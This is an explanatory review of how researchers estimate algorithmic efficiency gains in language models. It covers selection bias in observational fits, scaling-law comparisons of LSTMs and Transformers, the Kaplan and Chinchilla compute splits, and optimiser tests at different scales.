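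### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

A related problem arises even if every algorithm's gain is the same at all scales. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) notes that Ho and colleagues' formula makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date. This implies that all labs had equally good algorithms in any given year, which is hard to believe.

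Whitfill adds a term ε for how much better or worse a model's algorithms are than the trend for its year. To keep the algebra short, the argument considers only training text and treats the model as large enough for its size not to matter. It also sets the loss floor to zero. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − q(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The dataset records L, D and Y, but not ε. Labs choose how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in smaller experiments, so ε is probably related to the amount of training text. Leaving it out can therefore bias the estimates.

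If labs with better algorithms also use more data, both advantages lower their losses, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to data. The estimate of β is then too high, which makes the estimated yearly rate of progress, q/β, too low. Both errors reverse if labs with better algorithms use less data.

Whitfill finds either direction plausible. A lab with a large dataset may also have the strongest engineers, but a lab that can win with a modest dataset has less reason to build an enormous one.

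In a simulation using the real dataset sizes and dates, Whitfill set true progress at 45 per cent a year. When the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, estimated progress was only 16.5 per cent a year. When it was −0.5, the estimate was 93 per cent. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact size of these errors seriously, since it depends on how much algorithms vary between labs.

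The size of the correction depends on two estimates of β. Controlled training experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, give about 0.37, while the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gave 0.040. If the experimental value is right, the paper divided by a β about nine times too small, which made its rate of progress about nine times too fast. The required compute would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold.

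Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Whitfill's equations suggest that selection can't be the whole explanation. When selection pushes β down, it also pushes q up, because improvements that came from growing datasets are attributed to the date. For selection alone to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.040, it would have to raise q by about 0.33 times the yearly growth in ln D, but Ho and colleagues' first estimate of q was only 0.036. The corrected q would be negative, meaning that algorithms had been getting worse, if datasets grew by more than about 12 per cent a year, and training datasets grew much faster than that.

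Ho and colleagues instead explain the small exponent by noting that most of their models fall in a middle range of compute where the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws have similar slopes, which makes a small exponent hard to distinguish from a large one. Whitfill's argument still shows that the reported rate could be badly wrong in either direction, and it applies to almost every estimate based on published models. The ninefold figure is better read as a warning about the method than as a replacement estimate.

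### Newer estimates and their ranges

Language models improve so much that individual benchmarks soon become too easy to measure their progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Its statistical model assumes that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as a model's capability rises past the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can also compare models that have no benchmark in common.

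The paper then applies its equation for capability, k·ln(compute) + b, in which better algorithms raise b. Because time and compute are linked, it estimates k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data, and their k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

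The estimate of k is the least reliable part, because each family had only four models. The original LLaMA and LLaMA 2 gave slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply yearly gains of about 5 and 4. LLaMA 3.1 gave a slope of 0.12, which implies a yearly gain of about 20. The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 result as suspect but keeps it because there is no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the overall range is 1 to 50.

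The estimate uses one value of k for every model, so it can't show whether the required compute is falling faster at 10^25 FLOPs than at 10^21. The paper leaves this question open for lack of data.

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI compares these results with other recent estimates. Aaron Scher draws fixed-score lines at many levels of capability, while Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker use a statistical model. The table also includes the earlier studies, with halving times converted to yearly gains.

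| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | fixed score | 1.7 | not given here |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | fitted law | 2.5 | not given here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | fitted law | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher, 2025 | fixed scores | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | fitted law | 6 | 1 to 50 |
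| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges differ in kind. Scher's and Anson Ho's are 80 per cent intervals around personal judgements. Scher's fitted lines had a median of 16. Anson Ho's guess also covers training after the main training run, which the 2024 language-model study left out. The higher recent numbers are therefore not evidence that progress has sped up.

The agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these studies draw on public data about well-known models and all are affected by the same link between time and compute. According to the review, the statistical methods tend to assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, while the fixed-score methods lack enough good data to detect such a dependence.

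Anson Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would compound to about a millionfold, yet their designs are not very different. The review suggests that better training data and scale-dependent gains both contribute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This comparison implies a slower gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

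### Data that would separate time from scale

In principle, four results would be enough to estimate how gains from a better algorithm vary with scale. They would cover an old and a new algorithm, each at a small and a large compute budget, with performance close enough to compare. Published results mostly pair old algorithms with small budgets and new ones with large budgets, so comparing them mixes the effect of better algorithms with the effect of more compute. Results for old algorithms at large budgets and new ones at small budgets would separate the two effects.

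Testing new algorithms on small budgets is the cheaper gap to fill, but a fair comparison takes some work. In a discussion of the vision study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one contributor to the analysis said that models trained with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help the analysis substantially. However, techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and researchers have little incentive to make algorithms work well on small budgets. The contributor thought this would make compute and data look like tighter limits than they are. A poor result from a scaled-down modern model could reflect a real limit of the technique or a lack of tuning.

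If developers released several sizes of model from each generation of a family, trained with the same recipe and with their compute disclosed, researchers could estimate a slope for each generation and check whether the slopes had changed. The measurements would need to be precise, because in the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a slope only 10 per cent steeper makes the gain 2.5 times as large at 10^25 FLOPs as at 10^21. The three LLaMA slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20, and much of that spread could be noise.

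Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much compute labs used without changing the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage that affected only some labs might qualify, although a lab short of chips might work harder on efficiency as a result. Researchers could instead assign the compute and the algorithm themselves, training old algorithms on larger budgets than anyone gave them at the time and using the same data and test as for the new ones.

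## Training experiments that compare old and new language models

Gundlach and colleagues chose the algorithms and training budgets themselves, and trained an LSTM and two versions of the Transformer on the same text at a range of sizes. Their final runs took three days on eight V100s, which are data-centre GPUs from 2017. The models are therefore tiny, and any conclusion about large models is an extrapolation.

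An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, which has to hold everything the network retains from earlier in the passage. Learned gates control how much of the memory to keep and what to add. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps every earlier token in its window available. Its attention mechanism scores those tokens for relevance and blends in information from the ones that score highest.

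Transformers also suit GPUs better because they process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM processes them one at a time. FLOP counts don't measure this advantage, so the gains below don't reflect much of the reason developers switched to transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with 40 tokens per parameter. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, can ruin such a comparison. So for each design, they ran short trials of eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, then fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with model size.

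### Small improvements and their combined effect

The two Transformers differ in four components that researchers changed after 2017. To measure each change separately, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with its older version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because it was the lowest that every version could reach.

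| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalising before each layer's main computation | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Learning rate that follows a cosine curve | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

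Normalisation takes up two rows because its position and its form both changed. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the older one. But when Gundlach and colleagues restored all the older components at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33 times. In the comparison with the LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the excess in the second probably comes from the same four components.

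Their explanation is that parts of a design are adapted to each other. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing old and new engines in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines had improved. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas the individual training runs give 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

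Either way, six years of adjustments to the Transformer saved little compute at this scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests allowing roughly another factor of two for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out, and notes that their study stops in mid-2023. They looked only at inventions that had become standard, mostly in larger models, and didn't try to invent anything that works especially well at 3.6 million parameters.

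### The gain from LSTM to Transformer

For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the reducible loss as A·C^(−a), with a floor of 1.9.

| Design | A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Older Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM has the lowest A, which would make it the best of the three at a budget of one FLOP. But its curve falls the most slowly, and by extrapolation the modern Transformer overtakes it at about 10^13 FLOPs, far below the budget of any training run in the experiments. Putting the published fits into the earlier formulas gives the following gains for the modern Transformer over the LSTM.

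| Budget in FLOPs | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

These figures are calculated from the fits, and only the top row lies within the range of the experiments. In the bottom row, a Transformer would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs to match an LSTM trained with 10^22. An LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOPs to match a Transformer trained with 10^22, which is more than most developers could afford today for any model.

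The results are also very sensitive to rounding. An exponent published as 0.067 could be anything from 0.0665 to 0.0675. Even with the coefficients held fixed, rounding in the two exponents alone means the 340 could be between about 200 and 560, and the 3,200 between about 1,400 and 7,400.

The two Transformers have much closer exponents. By the same calculation, the modern Transformer's gain over the older one rises from about 1.1 to 1.9 as the older one's budget increases from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOPs. Over the same range, the gain over the LSTM grows almost 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as scale-invariant, which is a reasonable approximation because such a small difference in exponents is weak evidence that the gain depends on scale.

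### Dividing compute between model size and text

The other large scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues report comes from changing how compute is divided between model size and training text, without a new architecture. Training compute is about 6NT, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

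Later researchers traced the disagreement to several flaws in the 2020 experiments, including their small models and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues had also left embedding parameters out of their parameter counts. These parameters form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and they make up a large part of a small model. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) repeated the comparison with two-layer Transformers and likewise found that counting embedding parameters explains much of the discrepancy.

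To calculate what the correction was worth, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the reducible loss is true:

406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/T^0.28.

They then worked out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, in which N grows as C^0.73 and T as C^0.27, and asked how much compute a well-balanced model would need to match it. The gain is

1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512,

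where C is the budget of the model that follows Kaplan's rule. The table adds the split that each approach implies for the same budget.

| Budget in FLOPs | Kaplan's rule | Best split by Hoffmann's formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 650 million, 26 billion | 1.2 |
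| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

Kaplan's rule makes small models too small and large models too large. In between, at about 10^19 FLOPs, it is nearly right, so the gain shrinks almost to 1 before growing again. Gundlach and colleagues stress that the improvement is not a simple change of exponent, but it becomes one at very large budgets. There, the shortage of training text dominates the loss, which falls only as C^(−0.0756), with about half the exponent of the best split. The gain then grows roughly as the square root of compute. Their power-law approximation for large budgets gives a gain of 3.0 at 10^23 FLOPs, less than half the exact value.

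Developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly, although the formula assumes they did. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. Kaplan's rule would have given it about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Putting GPT-3's actual size and token count into Hoffmann's formula gives a gain from rebalancing of about 3, compared with 11 for a model built to the rule. The historical gain was therefore probably smaller than the gain in the table, at least for GPT-3.

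### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results with a twofold allowance for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, with the two scale-dependent changes accounting for 88 per cent of the logarithm of the gain. Those two changes multiply efficiency by about 1,270. Everything else multiplies it by about 2.65, which is almost exactly the twofold allowance times the 1.33 from the four newer components.

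The first version of the paper reported larger figures. It gave a gain of 6,930 by 2023, with 89 per cent from scale-dependent changes, and a gain of 21,400 by 2025, with 91 per cent from those changes. The paper's abstract on the 2026 ICML conference website still gives the 6,930 figure.

The total gain depends on whether the compute budget is the newer model's or the LSTM's. The paper puts the largest training runs of 2025 at 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, growing 4.2-fold a year, which implies about 10^22 in 2023. The published fits give a total gain of about 3,700 if the newer model has that budget, close to the paper's 3,360, but only about 600 if the LSTM has it. The paper formally defines the gain using the old algorithm's budget, so a reader who applied that definition to the 3,360 figure would overstate the gain more than fivefold.

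The revised total is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Gundlach and colleagues had suggested that better data, better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and many small innovations could explain the smaller gap in their first version. These may well explain the sevenfold gap too. But the 22,000 figure is itself an extrapolation with a very wide range, so near agreement between the two totals would be weak evidence that either is right.

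Efficiency gains are much smaller at small scale. Forethought reports that in the first version, holding compute at 10^18 FLOPs throughout reduced the 2025 total from 21,400 to 155. Most of the remaining gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, so someone who already had a Transformer in 2017 and never bought more compute would have gained much less than 155.

### Exponential progress against one algorithm and none against another

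The example below assumes that a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer several times, changing only the amount of compute, and that its gain over a dense Transformer (an ordinary one, which uses the whole network for every token) is always 2. The LSTM column therefore doubles the gains calculated from the published fits.

| Compute of the new model | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
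|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 180 | 2 |
| 10^20 | 1,100 | 2 |
| 10^22 | 6,500 | 2 |

At 4.2-fold growth a year, each row comes a little over three years after the one before. Although nothing new is invented in this example, efficiency improves by about 75 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM. It doesn't improve at all when measured against the dense Transformer. The first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gave 63 per cent for the LSTM comparison.

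The result is different again when the older model is a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, the gain from rebalancing shrinks slightly, so progress would seem to go backwards. Between 10^22 and 10^23, the gain more than doubles, even though the newer model is the same in both ranges.

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish this dependence on the reference algorithm from the usual warning that progress might stop. The trend measured against the LSTM could continue forever even if developers gain nothing over the algorithms they already have.

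The LSTM comparison arguably describes a real benefit, because a developer who moves from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs saves much more compute than before by using a Transformer instead of an LSTM. But that saving was available to anyone with the larger budget once the Transformer existed.

### How far to trust the LSTM curve

The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, by the usual approximation, and the largest LSTM used about half that. The fits start at 10^16 FLOPs, so they cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute. Extending them to 10^22 FLOPs means extrapolating across about five more orders of magnitude.

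The power laws fit the runs very closely, with a stated error of at most 0.001 in each exponent, but this doesn't show whether they hold beyond those runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested what happens if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. With the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOPs held at its measured value, the total for 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. The range widens to between 17 and 2.16 million if the coefficient is held fixed instead, but that also changes losses they had already measured. In every case, most of the measured gain still came from the two scale-dependent changes.

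Weak tuning of the LSTM could distort the comparison more than the choice of extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues started from settings that Gábor Melis and colleagues had published in 2017 for a much smaller dataset. Those settings include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it doesn't memorise its training text. Removing dropout lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the fitted curve, the same improvement with dropout left on would have taken about eight times the compute, a factor as large as the modern Transformer's entire measured gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3.

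Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, so the mistake does not affect their results, but other settings may have caused similar losses that went unnoticed. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They say more thorough tuning at every size might have given the LSTM a better curve.

Other differences between the designs also make the comparison less clean, even though the models shared a dataset. The Transformers got deeper as they got wider, while the LSTM had one layer at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers, which performed worse at every scale they tested, but that doesn't show what would work best at 10^22 FLOPs. Training also passed the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformers could look across 128. Passages this short may in turn have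 held the Transformers back, since one of their main advantages is that they can use long contexts.

The original Transformer results provide a rough check on Gundlach's fits. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares the compute of the first Transformers with that of rival translation systems that performed about as well or worse. One Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs and its rival used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of about 23-fold. Another used 2.3 × 10^19 and its rival used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 52-fold. For an LSTM with the same compute as the rivals, Gundlach's fits would predict gains of about 87-fold and 190-fold.

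The translation gains also increase with compute, but they are less than a third as large as the fits predict. One reason might be that the rivals were the best systems their developers could build, while the LSTM in the experiment was not. The comparison can't show this directly, because translation is a different task and at least the larger rival was not an LSTM. That rival was an ensemble, meaning its developers trained several networks and averaged their outputs, which takes a lot of compute for the performance it achieves.

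*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared a modernised LSTM with Transformers and found that the LSTM reached lower losses for the same training compute, with an advantage that grew with context length. This doesn't contradict the historical estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who deliberately excluded LSTM variants developed after 2018. It does mean that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTMs of 2017 doesn't extend to all networks that read text one token at a time.

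It is also an example of researchers finding large gains in a neglected line of work. But they drew on eight years of experience with other architectures, so we can't tell how much of the improvement could have been achieved in 2017.

### Whether architecture can change the exponent

Gundlach and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found little difference in exponents between architectures. Joel Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs with another recurrent design in 2017, and Yamini Bansal and colleagues compared several kinds of translation model in 2022, including a hybrid of the LSTM and the Transformer. Both studies measured how performance improves with more data, whereas Gundlach's exponents describe how it improves when developers increase model size and data together. The 2017 study also did not include a Transformer. These results make it unlikely that architecture changes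 the exponent as a general rule, but they are weak evidence against a change in this particular case.

Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers scale better than LSTMs on speech. Kaplan and colleagues had reported the same for text in 2020, at least with respect to the number of parameters.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that architecture affects only the coefficients. They split a language model's reducible loss into three parts. The part due to incomplete training is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of how Softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, behaves when one answer is much more likely than the rest. The part due to limited width is inversely proportional to width, because a network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts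 interfere with each other. The part due to limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, because the layers do similar work and average out each other's errors.

Balancing the three parts gives a loss that falls as C^(−1/6), whatever the details of the data or the network. Liu and Gore found a good fit to the losses of two Transformer families, Chinchilla and Farseer. By their account, a better architecture lowers the loss curve by a fixed proportion, so its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale.

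Liu and Gore predict an exponent of about 0.167, far above the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the modern Transformer. The theory is meant for large, well-trained models, and Liu and Gore left out insufficiently trained ones when fitting the Chinchilla data. If they are right, exponents measured on models with a few million parameters describe a temporary stage and should not be extended to 10^22 FLOPs. But exponents also vary widely between datasets and fitting methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite values from 0.092 to 0.154 for Transformers, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports 0.212 for two-layer models.

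Liu and Gore's theory also does not rule out a difference between LSTMs and Transformers. It derives the depth term from the behaviour of Transformer layers, and they allow that other kinds of network might have different exponents. If a similar term applied to LSTMs, it would never shrink in a network kept at one layer. The loss curve would flatten, and fitting it with the usual floor would give a low exponent. Part of the gap could then come from keeping the LSTM shallow.

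Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side, because they found exponent changes within the Transformer family and tuned every design separately. They trained eight designs at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. One design added an operation between groups of layers that rescales the signal and mixes in an earlier layer's output. This didn't change the number of parameters or FLOPs, but the design's gain over the standard Transformer rose from 1.12 at the smallest budget to 1.25 at the largest. For a model that also became deeper partway through training, the gain rose from 1.30 to 1.55.

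They then trained this growing model with eight times the largest budget used in the fits. Its loss was 0.03 lower than the fitted curve predicted. Gundlach and colleagues have no comparable test of their LSTM curve.

However, the gains imply exponents only about 2 and 4 per cent higher than the standard Transformer's, while the modern Transformer's exponent in Gundlach's fits is 39 per cent higher than the LSTM's. A small effect of architecture on the exponent is more plausible than one that large, and the multi-thousandfold gains depend on the larger effect.

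Chen and colleagues also found that the improvement in the exponent disappeared when they reused the standard Transformer's settings for the model with the added operation. They suggest that earlier studies missed such effects for this reason. By the same reasoning, a design that is tuned less well as it grows will seem to have a low exponent even if nothing is wrong with the design itself, which is the main worry about the LSTM.

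The added operation improved the exponent when models became deeper with scale, but when Chen and colleagues increased only the width, the gain was the same at every budget. They think the operation helps because layers deep in a standard Transformer do too little, so deeper models benefit more.

Evidence from other fields supports the possibility that architecture can change scaling exponents. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reviews work on neural networks that calculate the forces between atoms, where building the right physical symmetries into the network changes its exponents. It also describes experiments on artificial languages with a nested structure, in which convolutional networks improve faster with scale than Transformers do. In both cases the architecture matches the structure of the problem, which helps explain why the many changes that only make a Transformer train more smoothly would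 not change its exponent.

### Experiments at two model sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested individual techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every version was trained for 50,000 steps. The paper defined a technique's gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps it needed to reach the baseline's final loss. When a technique never reached that loss, the paper compared it with the baseline at the technique's own best loss.

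| Technique | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention shares some of the attention mechanism's stored data to save memory, and sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens. The team had classed these two techniques as compute-dependent and the other three as compute-independent. They concluded that the table supports this division because only multi-query and sparse attention did better in the larger model.

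The table fits this division less well. When the model roughly doubled in size, the gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding fell, and the gain from combining them with FlashAttention fell by almost half. A gain that falls this much is not scale-invariant, unless the short training runs distorted the result. They may have, since both models trained for the same number of steps, which left the larger one further from the end of its training. The combined gains are close to the products of the separate ones, 3.65 and 1.92, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found a large shortfall.

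The larger model's reported gains also contradict its reported losses. The paper gives a lowest loss of 3.542 for the baseline, 3.535 for multi-query attention and 3.418 for sparse attention. Both techniques therefore beat the baseline's lowest loss within 50,000 steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, not 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention helps the larger model by a good margin, which would strengthen the case for scale dependence.

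Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, suggested in an essay for Epoch AI that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. He based this mainly on the team's estimates from earlier papers, which put the gain at 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention. Multiplying these and taking logarithms, as Gundlach and colleagues do, gives a share of about 86 to 89 per cent. Their own figure is 88 per cent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures depend mostly on a large gain for the Transformer, and separate gains may not multiply.

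Readers objected to the experiments when Josephson posted the essay on a discussion forum. One commenter, who had read a version of the paper without the sparse attention tests, pointed out that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent technique with results. The commenter added that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run, which the experiments did not measure, and that nobody expects it to reduce the loss. The paper itself cites a twelvefold speed-up in generating text. One would therefore expect a training gain near 1 at any size, and the rise from 0.67 is hard to interpret.

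The same commenter had a more basic objection to the claim that the best improvements take a lot of compute to discover. The papers that introduced the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention used final runs of around 10^19 FLOPs, which is about an hour on one modern data-centre GPU and roughly seven orders of magnitude less than frontier training runs. An improvement can save more compute at large scale and still be easy to find at small scale. Its discovery depends on whether researchers can predict the larger saving from small experiments, for instance by fitting scaling laws.

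Tom Davidson made a similar argument, noting that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few organisations could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies in the essay that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs, which may be enough to reveal gains that a university group would miss. That could be true of recent discoveries, which labs mostly keep secret, but it doesn't fit the Transformer well. By Gundlach's measurements, the Transformer was already about seven times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^16 FLOPs, which a single graphics card can perform in an hour.

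## Optimisers, expert models, data and post-training at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes to a network's architecture. Over the same years, developers adopted new optimisers (the rules for adjusting a network's parameters), split networks into specialised parts, improved the training text and added more post-training. Researchers have tested several of these at more than one scale, but often disagree about whether the gains grow or shrink as scale increases. Much of the disagreement comes from how well they tuned each method they compared.

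### How the newer optimisers work

Each training step calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimiser is the rule that turns this gradient into a change in the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. This evens out the step sizes, but it treats every parameter separately.

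Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in large matrices, and newer optimisers adjust each matrix as a whole. One of them, Muon, starts from the averaged gradient of a matrix, which one can always write as

M = UΣVᵀ.

Singular value decomposition writes a gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the gradient in each direction. Muon discards Σ and uses UVᵀ, so the weights change as much in directions where the gradient is weak as in those where it is strong. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. SOAP, a related optimiser, rotates the gradient into nearly uncorrelated directions and applies Adam's averaging in those directions.

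### Whether Muon's gain shrinks as models grow

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For each model size, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match each alternative's loss. The models being compared were the same size, so the ratio of token counts is also the ratio of compute.

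Wen and colleagues found that, once they had tuned every optimiser, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier papers had claimed twofold speedups, but a poor baseline could explain a claim of that size, because changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe could make it up to twice as fast. Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from between 1.3 and 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The researchers fitted curves to 16 runs and used them to predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

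However, the gain grew when a model of a given size trained on more text. Ten times the compute therefore tends to increase the gain if the developer uses it all for a longer run, but to reduce the gain if it goes to a larger model.

The 1.2-billion-parameter result is also the least carefully tuned. A full search at that size for every optimiser would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the prediction for Muon was worse, Muon's gain would appear to shrink at this size even if its true gain did not.

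Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that poorly chosen settings explain most of the conflicting results. They note that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40 per cent in compute. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as a network gets wider and deeper. The optimisers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters under these rules, but the gain quickly vanished when the scaling rules were wrong. This is good evidence that bad settings can cause a decline, though it doesn't prove that they caused the one Wen and colleagues saw.

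In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) shows how much tuning matters by testing a change to Muon's weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters at every step. The new version had a gain of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03 when each was tuned separately. Over an eightfold range of model sizes, the gap in loss between the versions fell from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte with the same settings, but rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051 with separate tuning.

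The efficiency gain may have stayed constant even though the gap fell. If the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, compute rose 64-fold. With an exponent of 0.1, a constant efficiency gain would then shrink a gap of 0.035 to about 0.023. The tuned version's gap rose, so by the same reasoning its efficiency gain grew, although the gain probably stayed below 10 per cent.

### Constant factor or exponent?

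*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) examines whether Muon improves the scaling law's constant or its exponent. The published answers differ. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found nearly identical exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. Muon's gain was 1.55 (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63), and the modified version's was 2.01. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that as compute increased, Muon's gain shrank, while the gain from the paper's own optimiser, ADANA, rose to about 1.4.

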